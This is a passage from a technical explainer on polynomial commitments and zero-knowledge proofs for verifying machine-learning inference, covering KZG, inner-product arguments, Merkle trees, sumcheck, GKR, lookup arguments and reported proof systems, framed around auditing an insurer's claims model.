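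An inner-product argument proves the dot product without sending the row. It repeatedly halves the vector. With four numbers a₁ to a₄, for example, the prover sends L = g₁^a₃ · g₂^a₄ and R = g₃^a₁ · g₄^a₂, and the verifier replies with a random number u. The new numbers are a₁ + a₃/u and a₂ + a₄/u, and the new generators are g₁ · g₃^u and g₂ · g₄^u. Multiplying out shows that the commitment to the shorter vector is

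C′ = L^(1/u) · C · R^u

so the verifier can compute it without knowing the numbers. The public vector shrinks in step, and similar correction terms keep track of the dot product. A vector of about a million numbers shrinks to one number in 20 rounds, during which the prover sends 40 group elements.

In *KZG vs IPA vs FRI*, Campagnaro, Callegari and colleagues give typical proof sizes of 1.5 to 3 kilobytes for this method. However, the verifier has to compute the final generator from the original ones, which takes time proportional to the length of the vector, although some systems spread this work over many proofs.

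### Pairings and the KZG commitment

A pairing is a map e that takes two group elements to an element of another group, with

e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab)

A pairing lets a verifier check one multiplication of numbers hidden in exponents. Kate and colleagues used this to build the KZG polynomial commitment, in which each evaluation proof is a single group element.

A setup procedure picks a random secret α and publishes g, g^α, g^(α²), …, g^(α^t). A model with the weights 3, 2 and 1 can be represented by the polynomial f(x) = 3 + 2x + x². The commitment is C = g^(f(α)), which the owner computes without knowing α, as g³ · (g^α)² · g^(α²).

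To prove that f(z) = y, the owner uses a fact from school algebra: x − z divides f(x) − y exactly when f(z) = y. At z = 2, the value is 11, and f(x) − 11 = x² + 2x − 8 = (x − 2)(x + 4). The quotient is q(x) = x + 4, and the proof is w = g^q(α) = g^α · g⁴. The verifier checks that

e(C/g^y, g) = e(w, g^(α−z))

which holds when f(α) − y = q(α)(α − z). For the false value 12 the division leaves a remainder, and no polynomial q satisfies the equation.

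Binding depends on the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption that no efficient algorithm, given the published powers, can output a number c of its choice together with g^(1/(α+c)), except with negligible probability. If a provider could prove two different values y and y′ of the weight polynomial at the same point z, with proofs w and w′, it could claim one value to the auditor and the other to the customer. Dividing the two verification equations would give (w/w′)^(α−z) = g^(y′−y). Raising w/w′ to the power 1/(y′ − y) would then produce g^(1/(α−z)), which breaks the assumption with c = −z.

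This assumption is stronger than the discrete logarithm assumption, because anyone who could solve discrete logarithms could compute α from g^α. An attack on KZG might also exploit the additional powers of α without solving the discrete logarithm problem in general.

The argument also doesn't establish knowledge soundness, because it doesn't show that a successful prover knows any polynomial. Security proofs often establish this property in the algebraic group model, which Fuchsbauer, Kiltz and Loss introduced in *The Algebraic Group Model and its Applications* (2017). In this model, an attacker who outputs a group element must also state how to build it by multiplying powers of the group elements received so far. The attacker may otherwise use any method, including ones that exploit the elements' representation as bits.

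A prover who outputs C in this model must express it as a product of powers of g, g^α, g^(α²) and so on. The exponents are the coefficients of a polynomial, so the extractor can read them off. An attacker who breaks the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption in this model can also recover α from the published powers of g. To output g^(1/(α+c)), the attacker must supply a polynomial P with P(α) = 1/(α + c). Then α is a root of the known polynomial (x + c)P(x) − 1, which standard methods can find.

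A real attacker might produce a useful group element without knowing such a representation, so a proof in this model is weaker evidence than a proof that doesn't rely on it. The older generic group model restricts attackers further. It assumes that they gain nothing from the bits of group elements, which Lipmaa, Parisella and Siim call questionable.

Many provers batch their KZG openings, combining many polynomials and points into one proof. Researchers had analysed such methods mainly in idealised models. *Bolzano* (2026) describes how a language-model research system proved, without an idealised model, that a variant of KZG batching has special soundness, the main step towards knowledge soundness. The scheme's designers checked the proof.

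Plain KZG contains no randomness, so a competitor can test a guess about the weights by recomputing C. Kate and colleagues give a second version that hides the weights unconditionally by adding a random polynomial under another generator. The number of published powers limits the size of the polynomial. At 48 bytes per power, a single polynomial with a billion weights would need 48 gigabytes of setup data. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) avoids this by splitting the model's tensors (arrays of numbers) into smaller polynomials.

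### The secret left over from setup

The owner and the verifier never need α, but anyone who knows it can forge proofs. For any commitment C, any point z and any false value y, the forger computes

w = (C/g^y)^(1/(α−z))

Substituting this into the verification equation shows that it passes. The forger doesn't need to know the committed weights or solve a hard problem. Someone who knows α can also commit to one set of weights and later open the commitment to another. If α were 5, the weights (3, 2, 1) and (13, 0, 1) would have the same commitment, since their polynomials both equal 38 at 5.

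The simulator in the zero-knowledge definition that Chen and colleagues use also has the setup secret. Such a trapdoor is harmless in a security argument, but in practice nobody can be allowed to hold it.

Developers therefore generate the powers in a ceremony with many participants. *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* describes the basic step. A participant picks a random number Δ, raises the i-th published power to Δ^i, which replaces the secret α with αΔ, and then deletes Δ. Recovering the final secret requires every participant's number, so one honest participant is enough to protect it. Each participant also has to prove that the update was correct. Otherwise, a saboteur could publish arbitrary group elements.

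*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) relies on an existing setup from a ceremony with 75 active participants. An auditor has to trust that at least one of them was honest, unless the auditor took part and deleted their own secret number.

### Merkle trees over encoded weights

A Merkle tree uses a collision-resistant hash function to commit to a long list. The owner hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To reveal one item, the owner sends the item and the neighbouring hash at each level. The verifier recomputes the path and compares the result with the root.

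Collision resistance makes this commitment binding. Suppose the owner could reveal two different items at the same position. Both paths would start from different items but end at the same root, so at some level two different inputs would have the same hash, which is a collision.

The owner arranges the weights in a matrix, extends each row with an error-correcting code and builds the tree over the columns of the extended matrix. The code ensures that two different rows differ in many places after encoding. If the tree were built over the raw weights, a verifier who sampled a few of them would probably miss a change to one.

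For example, the matrix rows (3, 1) and (2, 5) represent the lines 3 + x and 2 + 5x. The values of these lines at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the encoded rows (3, 4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 12, 17). Two different lines meet at most once, so two different encoded rows differ in at least three of the four places.

The four weights are also the coefficients of f(x) = 3 + x + 2x² + 5x³. To prove that f(10) = 5,213, the prover sends the first row plus 100 times the second, which is (203, 501). The verifier checks that 203 + 10 · 501 = 5,213 and encodes the combined row as (203, 704, 1205, 1706). The prover then reveals a random column of the committed matrix. If it is the second column, (4, 7), the verifier checks that 4 + 100 · 7 = 704.

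A prover who claimed 5,223 could send (203, 502), but the encoding of that row is (203, 705, 1207, 1709), which does not match three of the four columns. With longer rows and more samples, the verifier is very unlikely to miss such an error. The verifier must also test that the committed rows are close to valid encodings, because a dishonest prover can build a tree over any data. Revealed columns can leak weights. The first column here, (3, 2), consists of two of the original weights, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask the weights with random numbers.

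With 2^30 weights in a square matrix, each column contains 32,768 numbers, or about 260 kilobytes at eight bytes each, and the verifier may need a hundred or more columns. Later schemes send less data. *A Survey of Multivariate Polynomial Commitment Schemes* (Nam, 2023) describes Orion, which also encodes the columns and uses a second proof to cover most of the checks. Orion's proofs grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of weights, rather than with the square root of that number. FRI, a widely used alternative, commits to a polynomial's values at many points and halves the list in each round. Campagnaro and colleagues give typical FRI proof sizes of 40 to 200 kilobytes.

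Hash-based schemes need no secret setup because a hash function is a public program with no trapdoor to delete. Cryptographers also expect these schemes to resist quantum computers. Shor's quantum algorithm computes discrete logarithms efficiently by exploiting the regular repetition of powers in a group. Good hash functions have no known pattern like this. The known quantum attacks on them only speed up a search, and designers can offset the speedup with longer hashes. zkSecurity cautions that the hash-based proof systems in use when it wrote did not have parameters large enough to do this.

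### Comparing the four families

The proof sizes below are for proving a polynomial's value at one point. The lattice figure comes from Greyhound and is for polynomials of degree up to 2^30. The others are typical sizes that Campagnaro and colleagues give. A full proof about a network also contains other parts.

| Family | Hard problem | Setup | Proof size | Algebraic structure | Quantum resistance |
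|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm (Pedersen with an inner-product argument) | Find a from g and g^a | Public generators, no secret | 1.5–3 KB | Commitments combine freely | Binding fails, hiding survives |
| Pairings (KZG) | Find c and g^(1/(α+c)) from the powers of α | Ceremony with a secret α | About 48 bytes | Commitments combine freely, and a pairing checks one multiplication | Binding fails, hiding survives only in the blinded version |
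| Hash functions (Merkle tree with FRI) | Find two inputs with the same hash | Public hash function, no secret | 40–200 KB | Roots do not combine | Believed, if hashes are long enough |
| Lattices (Greyhound) | Find a short solution to random linear equations over polynomials (Module-SIS) | Public random matrix, no secret | 53 KB | Commitments combine while vectors stay short | Believed |

Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, list five properties they consider critical for validating AI systems. KZG lacks two of them, because its setup requires a secret and it is not secure against quantum computers. Its advantage is that its proofs are small, which matters most when many people have to store or check them. *SoK* (2025), a review of succinct proof systems, suggests pairing-based schemes for blockchains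 for this reason, and hash-based schemes where quantum resistance is necessary.

Proof size is a poor guide to how much computation the prover must do. Campagnaro and colleagues report a benchmark in which a FRI implementation committed to about ten million numbers per second on a laptop, roughly ten times as many as the best KZG implementations at moderate sizes. On a server with 96 cores, FRI was only two or three times as fast.

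### The insurer's commitment after a leak or a collision

Suppose that the insurer committed to its model with KZG, passed the audit and later obtained the setup's secret α. It could then deny a claim using a harsher model and forge the polynomial values needed for the customer's proof, which would pass every check without any change to the published commitment. The strong Diffie–Hellman problem would be as hard as before, and commitments under a different setup would still be binding, but the exposure of α would affect every provider that used the same setup.

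The original audit remains sound if the insurer did not have α at the time, though the proof contains no evidence of that. The insurer can't fix this by moving to a new scheme and proving that the new commitment contains the same weights, because the old commitment now opens to any model. The auditor would have to test the model again. If the insurer used the blinded version, the leak doesn't expose the weights.

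Suppose the insurer has published a Merkle root, and a researcher later finds two unrelated files with the same hash. This collision doesn't let the insurer replace its model, because it would need different weights that produce the published root. For a sound 256-bit hash, finding them takes about 2^256 attempts, compared with 2^128 for finding any collision.

Finding collisions would have helped the insurer before it published the root. It could have made many slightly altered versions of an accurate model and of a harsh one, searched for a pair with the same root, and then shown the auditor the accurate version. If this search was infeasible when the insurer published the root, the old commitment still binds it.

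New proofs are less safe, because the prover builds new Merkle trees over intermediate values for each decision and could exploit collisions in them. The insurer should therefore switch to a stronger hash function. Unlike in the KZG case, it can then prove that a new commitment contains the weights under the old root, so the auditor does not have to repeat the audit.

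## How a proof of a network's output is built

When the insurer denies a claim, it has to prove that the committed network produced that decision from the customer's data. A polynomial commitment lets a prover show the value of a committed polynomial at one point. The rest of the proof reduces checking a run of the network, which may involve billions of multiplications, to checking a few such values. Almost all of this reduction is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. The proof needs the hardness assumption when the verifier relies on a commitment to weights it never reads.

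### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of matrix products. A layer multiplies a matrix A, which holds its inputs, by a matrix B, which holds its weights. Suppose that, written row by row,

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

and the prover claims that the product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The comparison of A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r, described earlier, is called Freivalds' check after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23), and both A(Br) and Cr equal (63, 143). If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 for the last entry, Cr would have been (63, 145).

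An unlucky vector can miss the error. With r = (1, 0), for example, the check ignores the second column of C. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the probability of a miss is easy to bound:

1. Let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j.
2. The check passes only if Dr = 0, so the sum of row i's entries times the entries of r must be zero.
3. Fix every entry of r except rⱼ. Since d has an inverse modulo p, exactly one value of rⱼ makes the sum zero.
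4. The verifier draws rⱼ from p equally likely values, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

This argument holds however much computing power the prover has, as long as the prover fixes C before learning r. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes 69 billion.

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a close relative of this check in ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 designed for proofs. A single random number z and its powers replace the random vector. In the example, the claimed product becomes 19 + 22z + 43z² + 50z³, and the verifier compares it with

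(1 + 3z²)(5 + 6z) + (2 + 4z²)(7 + 8z)

At z = 2, both sides equal 635. If an entry is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 3, so they agree for at most three values of z.

In both versions, somebody still has to read A, B and C. The customer may not see B, and a large network produces too many intermediate values to send.

### The sumcheck protocol for one layer

The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one value of a polynomial. To apply it to a matrix product, number the rows and columns from 0 and turn each matrix into a polynomial that takes the matrix entries as its values and has degree at most one in each variable. For the matrices above, these polynomials are

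A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k
B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y
C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

For instance, B(1, 0) = 7, which is the entry in the second row and first column of B. The rule for multiplying matrices says that C(x, y) is the sum of A(x, k)B(k, y) over k = 0 and k = 1. This equation also holds when x and y are not 0 or 1, so the verifier can test it at a random point:

1. The verifier picks x = 2 and y = 3. The claimed product gives C(2, 3) = 100.
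2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k)B(k, 3), which is 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks k = 4 and computes g(4) = 144.
5. It remains to check that A(2, 4) · B(4, 3) = 144. The true values are 9 and 16.

The claim about the whole product is now a claim about one value of A and one value of B. Suppose the last entry of C is 51, so that C(2, 3) is 106. The prover has to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 46 + 12k + 2k². This polynomial equals the true one only at k = 1. At k = 4 it gives 126, and the final check fails because 9 · 16 is not 126.

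In a layer with 4,096 inputs, k has 12 binary digits, and the prover and verifier run one round for each digit. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a false claim has at most a 2/p chance of escaping detection in each round, and at most a 24/p chance over all 12 rounds. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the general bound nd/|F| for n rounds with polynomials of degree d and challenges from a set F.

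Sable, a system for proving the output of large language models, uses a 31-bit prime because processors handle such small numbers quickly. With that prime, 24/p is about one in 89 million, which is too high if a cheating prover can try many times in private. Sable therefore draws the challenges from a larger number system with about 2^124 elements.

After computing the product, the honest prover performs a modest number of extra operations, proportional to the sizes of A and B rather than to the number of multiplications that the product required.

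### Working back through the layers

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a method in 2008, now known as GKR, that applies sumcheck to a whole computation. It treats the computation as a circuit whose gates add or multiply two values from the layer before. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, number the layers backwards from the output, layer 0. If Vᵢ is the polynomial that encodes the gate values of layer i, then

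Vᵢ(g) = Σ [add(g, u, v) · (Vᵢ₊₁(u) + Vᵢ₊₁(v)) + mult(g, u, v) · Vᵢ₊₁(u) · Vᵢ₊₁(v)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates u and v in the next layer. The public functions add and mult equal 1 if gate g adds or multiplies the values of u and v, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier starts with a claim about the output and uses sumcheck to reduce it to claims about two values of V₁. If it checked both claims separately, their number would double at every layer and exceed four billion after 32 layers. To merge them, the prover sends a polynomial that describes V₁ along the line through the two points, and the verifier checks it at a random point on that line. This leaves one claim for the next layer, and the process repeats until it reaches the input, where the verifier computes the value itself.

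Proof systems for neural networks usually give each matrix product its own sumcheck instead of breaking it into gates. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles et al., 2026) cites Thaler's observation that general-purpose GKR can make the prover many times slower than the multiplication itself, whereas a specialised protocol adds a fraction of a percent to the multiplication time. Each sumcheck leaves one claim about the layer's inputs and one about its weights. The verifier carries the input claim back to the previous layer and checks the weight claim at the end.

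### Lookup arguments for ReLU and softmax

Between matrix products, networks apply functions that are hard to express using addition and multiplication. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. For numbers in a limited range, the prover can instead show that every input-output pair appears in a public table. A table for ReLU on 8-bit numbers has 256 rows.

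Take a smaller table that covers inputs from −2 to 2, with the rows (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose a layer applies ReLU to −1, 2 and −1. In the lookup argument LogUp, the prover first commits to the three pairs and to the number of times each table row occurs. The verifier then picks a random β and replaces each pair (a, b) with a + βb. If β is 10, the layer's pairs become −1, 22 and −1. The claim is now that

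1/(Z + 1) + 1/(Z − 22) + 1/(Z + 1) = 2/(Z + 1) + 1/(Z − 22)

with one fraction per lookup on the left and one per used table row on the right. The verifier tests this equation at a random Z. If the prover had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, that pair would have become 9, and the left side would contain 1/(Z − 9). No fractions from the table can cancel this term, so the two sides would differ for almost every Z. The prover can add up the fractions in pairs, then add up the results, and prove the whole tree of additions with GKR.

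The argument fails if there are too many lookups. Adding p copies of the same fraction gives zero modulo p, so a prover could make the same false lookup p times without changing the sum. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups in one run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 16,384 tokens, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Sable therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30.

Softmax, which language models use to turn scores into weights that add up to one, takes several steps. For each row of scores, Sable proceeds as follows:

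1. It finds the largest score M.
2. It looks up the exponential of each score's distance below M. The table gives 1,024 for the largest score itself.
3. It adds the results.
4. It divides by the total with the help of a table of reciprocals, rounding in a prescribed way.

If two scores give 1,024 and 512, the total is 1,536, and the weights are about two thirds and one third.

A table with a row for every 64-bit number would be too large to store. Jolt Atlas relies heavily on lookups, so it breaks such tables into smaller parts whose values it can combine.

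### Where the hardness assumption enters

Consider a network with two weight matrices and a ReLU between them. The verifier knows the customer's data and the output, and holds commitments to the weights and to the values before and after the ReLU. The proof takes the following steps:

| Step | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The verifier evaluates the output's polynomial at a random point. | Statistical |
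| Sumcheck reduces this to one value of the second weight matrix and one value of the ReLU's outputs. | Statistical |
| A lookup argument links the ReLU's outputs to its inputs. | Statistical, if the prover fixed both beforehand |
| Sumcheck reduces a claim about the ReLU's inputs to one value of the first weight matrix and one value of the customer's data. | Statistical |
| The verifier evaluates the data's polynomial. | Exact |
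| The prover opens the commitments at the points that the earlier steps produced. | Computational, from binding |
| In a non-interactive proof, hash values replace the verifier's random choices. | Computational, from assumptions about the hash function |

Cryptographers often analyse the statistical steps in an idealised setting, where the prover hands over polynomials it can no longer change and the verifier may ask for their values at any point. In practice, a polynomial commitment replaces this handover. If the weights were public, the verifier would need no commitment to them because it could compute the required values itself, but it would have to read the whole model.

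The sumcheck example shows what happens if binding fails. The prover claimed 51 and then had to show that A(2, 4) · B(4, 3) = 126. The verifier knows that A(2, 4) is 9, so the prover needs B(4, 3) to be 14 instead of 16. With a secure commitment, the prover can't prove that value. A prover that can open its commitment to 14 passes every check, even though sumcheck works as designed.

In the example, the verifier learned that B(4, 3) is 16, which is one linear equation about the weights. A zero-knowledge proof must hide such values. In Jolt Atlas, the prover sends Pedersen commitments in place of the sumcheck messages, then proves that the committed messages would pass the verifier's checks. Pedersen commitments are binding only if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, so the sumcheck steps, whose security was statistical, now depend on that assumption too.

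### Linking the proof to the published commitment

Many proof systems lay out the whole computation in a large table and commit to the table's columns. The table contains the weights, but the customer also needs to check that they match the commitment the auditor signed. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Artemis* that research on proofs for machine learning had largely neglected the overhead of this check.

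The obvious method is to include the commitment algorithm in the computation that the prover proves. This is slow because proof systems and commitments generally use different kinds of arithmetic. To recompute an elliptic-curve commitment, for example, the prover must simulate each curve operation with many additions and multiplications modulo another prime. Hash functions designed for proofs reduce this work, but the method is still slow. Lycklama and colleagues found that, for some larger models, provers spent more than 90% of their time checking the commitment.

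Artemis compares polynomials instead of recomputing the commitment:

1. The prover adds a column to its table and copies the weights into it in the same order as in the published commitment. The proof system already has a cheap way to show that two cells are equal.
2. The verifier picks a random point.
3. The prover shows that the new column's polynomial and the published polynomial have the same value there.

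For the weights 3, 2 and 1 from the KZG example, the polynomial's value at 2 is 11. With the weights 3, 2 and 2 in the table, it would be 15. Two different polynomials with a million coefficients agree at fewer than a million points, so they almost certainly differ at a random point from a field of about 2^256 elements.

Lycklama and colleagues report that this cuts the overhead of commitment checks for VGG, an image classifier, from a factor of 11.5 to 1.1. Artemis works with any polynomial commitment whose commitments can be added, including those without a trusted setup.

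The prover also has to mask the values it compares. Lycklama and colleagues criticise an earlier system, VerITAS, because each of its proofs reveals some values of the published polynomial. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to the commitment doesn't fix this, because nobody knows in advance how many proofs the owner will make. An insurer that proves every decision for years could gradually reveal its model.

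### Exact integers and range checks

The proofs described so far concern whole numbers modulo a prime, but companies usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. On a graphics processor, the order depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, and all later words depend on that word.

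Proof systems quantise every value in the network, not just the weights. If the scale is 256, for example, 0.75 becomes 192. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result at scale 65,536, so the prover must divide by 256 and round. The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which has no rounding, but the prover can supply a quotient and a remainder and prove that they are correct.

When a proof uses arithmetic modulo the prime 101, the prover can show the result of dividing 37 by 10 by supplying a quotient q and remainder r with 10q + r = 37. The right answer is q = 3 and r = 7, but q = 50 and r = 42 also pass, because 542 equals 37 modulo 101. Requiring r to be between 0 and 9 isn't enough, since q = 34 and r = 0 still pass. The proof must also show that q is between 0 and 9. Then 10q + r is at most 99 and cannot wrap around the prime, so only the right answer passes.

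Such range checks take up a large part of the proof. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two frameworks, ezkl and zkml, in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* and found that many range checks are redundant because others elsewhere in the network already imply them. Their tool removed 25.5% of all constraints on average and reduced proving time by 33.4%.

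Removing checks by hand is dangerous. Suppose x + y = 10 and both numbers must lie between 0 and 10. Each range check follows from the other, so a programmer could safely remove one, but removing both would leave x unrestricted. A prover could then produce a valid proof of an output the network never gave.

### Sable's bit-exact inference

Sable proves that an integer language model produced a reply, bit for bit. Weights and layer inputs are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and a sum of up to 32,768 of their products stays below 2^29, well under Sable's prime. Every rounding step follows a fixed rule. The proof also covers the random choice of words, which depends on a number supplied by the client, and the rule for ending the reply. If the proof didn't cover the ending rule, a provider could cut an answer short and still produce a valid proof.

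Solberg reports that Sable proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

The integer model's predictions differ from those of the 16-bit original. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the two models' most likely next tokens matched at 86.3% of positions, and the integer model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.3% higher. Two related models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on question-answering tests. The proof applies to what customers receive only if the provider serves the integer model.

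Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof opens the weight commitment at 153 random places per column, and Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct all the weights. The system is therefore meant for models whose weights are public.

FlashProve, a separate system from Anthropic, also uses an integer model but hides the weights. According to Solberg's comparison, it proves outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses 16.15 billion for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token rather than a whole reply, and its hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

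### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Das and colleagues take a different approach, in which the prover and the verifier both round. The prover claims that an output y is close to the exact output C(x) of a circuit. For a chosen tolerance Δ, the protocol always accepts an honest prover whose error is at most a smaller bound Δ₀, and it rejects errors above Δ with high probability. It has no guarantee for errors in between.

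Ordinary sumcheck doesn't work with rounded arithmetic. Modulo a prime, two different polynomials disagree at almost every point, and the verifier can reject on any disagreement. A verifier that tolerates rounding has to ignore small disagreements, so a cheating prover could shrink its error a little in each round of the protocol until it fell within the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues showed earlier in 2026 how to control this for sumcheck alone.

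Das and colleagues extend the result to GKR by keeping every random challenge on the unit circle of the complex numbers, where they can bound how much an error shrinks. They work backwards from the input to choose a tolerance for each step, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every step. The protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

These results are theorems, with no measurements on a network. The precision that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. The gates only add and multiply, so ReLU would need a polynomial approximation or a separate method. A guarantee that the scores are nearly right also doesn't determine which word a language model should output when two scores are almost equal.

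*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) accepts more uncertainty so that the served model can stay unchanged. The provider runs its usual floating-point software and records intermediate values. It then proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct to within the rounding error of a single operation. Errors don't build up across blocks because the proof recomputes each block from its recorded inputs.

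Sampling limits what such a proof guarantees. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and always pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also describes a way to erase early parts of the prompt inside the network, which could save up to 92% of the computation on those parts, and says the system's guarantee does not cover it. The proof of zero knowledge for the faster version of the prover is still incomplete.

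### Proving times and sizes

The table lists developers' reported results for systems that prove a network's output. The figures for zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve come from the survey by Xia and colleagues, who warn that differences in security level, number format and input length make such results hard to compare. All the systems except FlashProve-Next prove integer versions of their models.

| System | Basis of the commitment | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hardware |
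|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Elliptic curves | Up to 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 KB | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | Elliptic curves | GPT-2 | 21.8 s per run | – | CPU server |
| ZKTorch | Strong Diffie–Hellman (KZG) | All models in the MLPerf Edge benchmark | Up to 6 times faster than a general framework | At most a third of that of specialised protocols | One server |
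| Jolt Atlas | Pairings (HyperKZG) | Up to GPT-2, 125 million parameters | – | – | No special hardware |
| DeepProve | – | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 174 tokens per minute | – | CPU server |
| ZK-DeepSeek | Elliptic curves and hash functions | Designed for DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | – | Constant, whatever the model's size | – |
| Sable | Hash functions | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
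| FlashProve | Hash functions | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | 18.8 MB | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve-Next | Hash functions | Qwen3-0.6B | 450.2 s, samples only | 8 MiB | One RTX 6000D GPU |

Solberg calculates that, after adjusting for model size and input length, Sable needs 40 to 64 times less proving time than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware. Sable's proofs are also hundreds of times larger than zkLLM's, and they are not zero-knowledge. Moving from elliptic curves to hash functions has mostly made proving faster but proofs longer. In ZKTorch, Chen and colleagues prove each basic operation separately, then keep the overall proof small by folding the many small proofs into one.

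The time needed to produce a proof depends on the length of the input as well as on the model. When Xia and colleagues measured proofs of fine-tuning, the time for opening the commitments to fixed weights stayed nearly constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew. The time spent on the weights per token therefore falls as inputs get longer. An insurer's claims model may be far smaller than any of these language models, and even zkGPT's 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server would be tolerable for a decision that takes days.

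### Lightweight proofs that rely on properties of networks

Some applications cannot wait even a few seconds. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce proving from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation. The server builds a Merkle tree over all the network's activations, which are the values its neurons produce, and the client checks one random path through the network:

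1. The client picks a random output neuron.
2. The server reveals that neuron's activation, all the activations that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
3. The client recomputes the neuron's activation and compares it with the revealed value.
4. The client picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

The path is necessary because testing isolated neurons works badly. Anchuri and colleagues found that when a server runs a different model, the discrepancies tend to appear only in the late layers, so a random neuron from an early layer would often pass.

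Collision resistance prevents the server from changing the activations after the client has chosen a path, but it doesn't guarantee that a false set of activations fails the test. For that, the protocol relies on what Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation, meaning that if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their internal activations must differ in ways that a few random checks will detect. This is a statistical property of trained networks, and the evidence for it comes from experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B.

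The formal guarantee covers a server that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. A server could also construct false activations designed to pass the test on most paths. Anchuri and colleagues tried this with gradient descent and by working backwards from a false output, and the test detected both attacks. They conjecture that the task is hard, but no reduction connects it to a problem other researchers have studied, and a better attack might succeed.

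The protocol suits clients who make many requests and can penalise a server caught cheating. If each test had a 50% chance of catching a false answer, for example, a server that cheated on 20 independent requests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected. The protocol suits the insurer less well, because a customer usually has only one claim to check and anyone who received the proof could see the revealed weights.

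## The evidence that these problems are hard

Nobody has proved that any of the problems behind these commitments is hard. Confidence that they are hard comes partly from theorems that connect one problem to another, and partly from many failed attempts to solve them. Both kinds of evidence changed in 2026, when AI systems began to find new proofs and new attacks.

### Why there is no proof

A proof that any one of these problems is hard would also prove that P differs from NP. P contains the problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP contains those whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. To check a solution to SIS, one multiplies it by A and measures its length. Checking a discrete logarithm or a hash collision is just as easy. If P equalled NP, efficient algorithms could therefore solve all of these problems.

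A proof that P differs from NP would not establish that cryptography is secure. It would show only that NP-hard problems, to which every problem in NP reduces, have some difficult instances. Cryptography needs random instances to be difficult, and its lattice problems are probably not NP-hard. The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert explains this gap in the podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026). The closest vector problem asks for the lattice point nearest to a given target, and its approximate version accepts any lattice point whose distance from the target is within a certain factor of the minimum. In August 2026 the AI developer OpenAI published a proof that the approximate version is still NP-hard in d dimensions for a factor of d^(1/400). Within days, other people using AI models had raised the factor to almost √d.

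NP-hardness for approximation factors of √d or more would contradict a widely held belief in complexity theory. Cryptography relies on related lattice problems being hard for factors such as d or d², while the best efficient algorithms only achieve factors close to 2^d. Peikert finds it somewhat reassuring that the NP-hard range now comes so near the cryptographic one, but he stresses that this is an impression and not a formal result.

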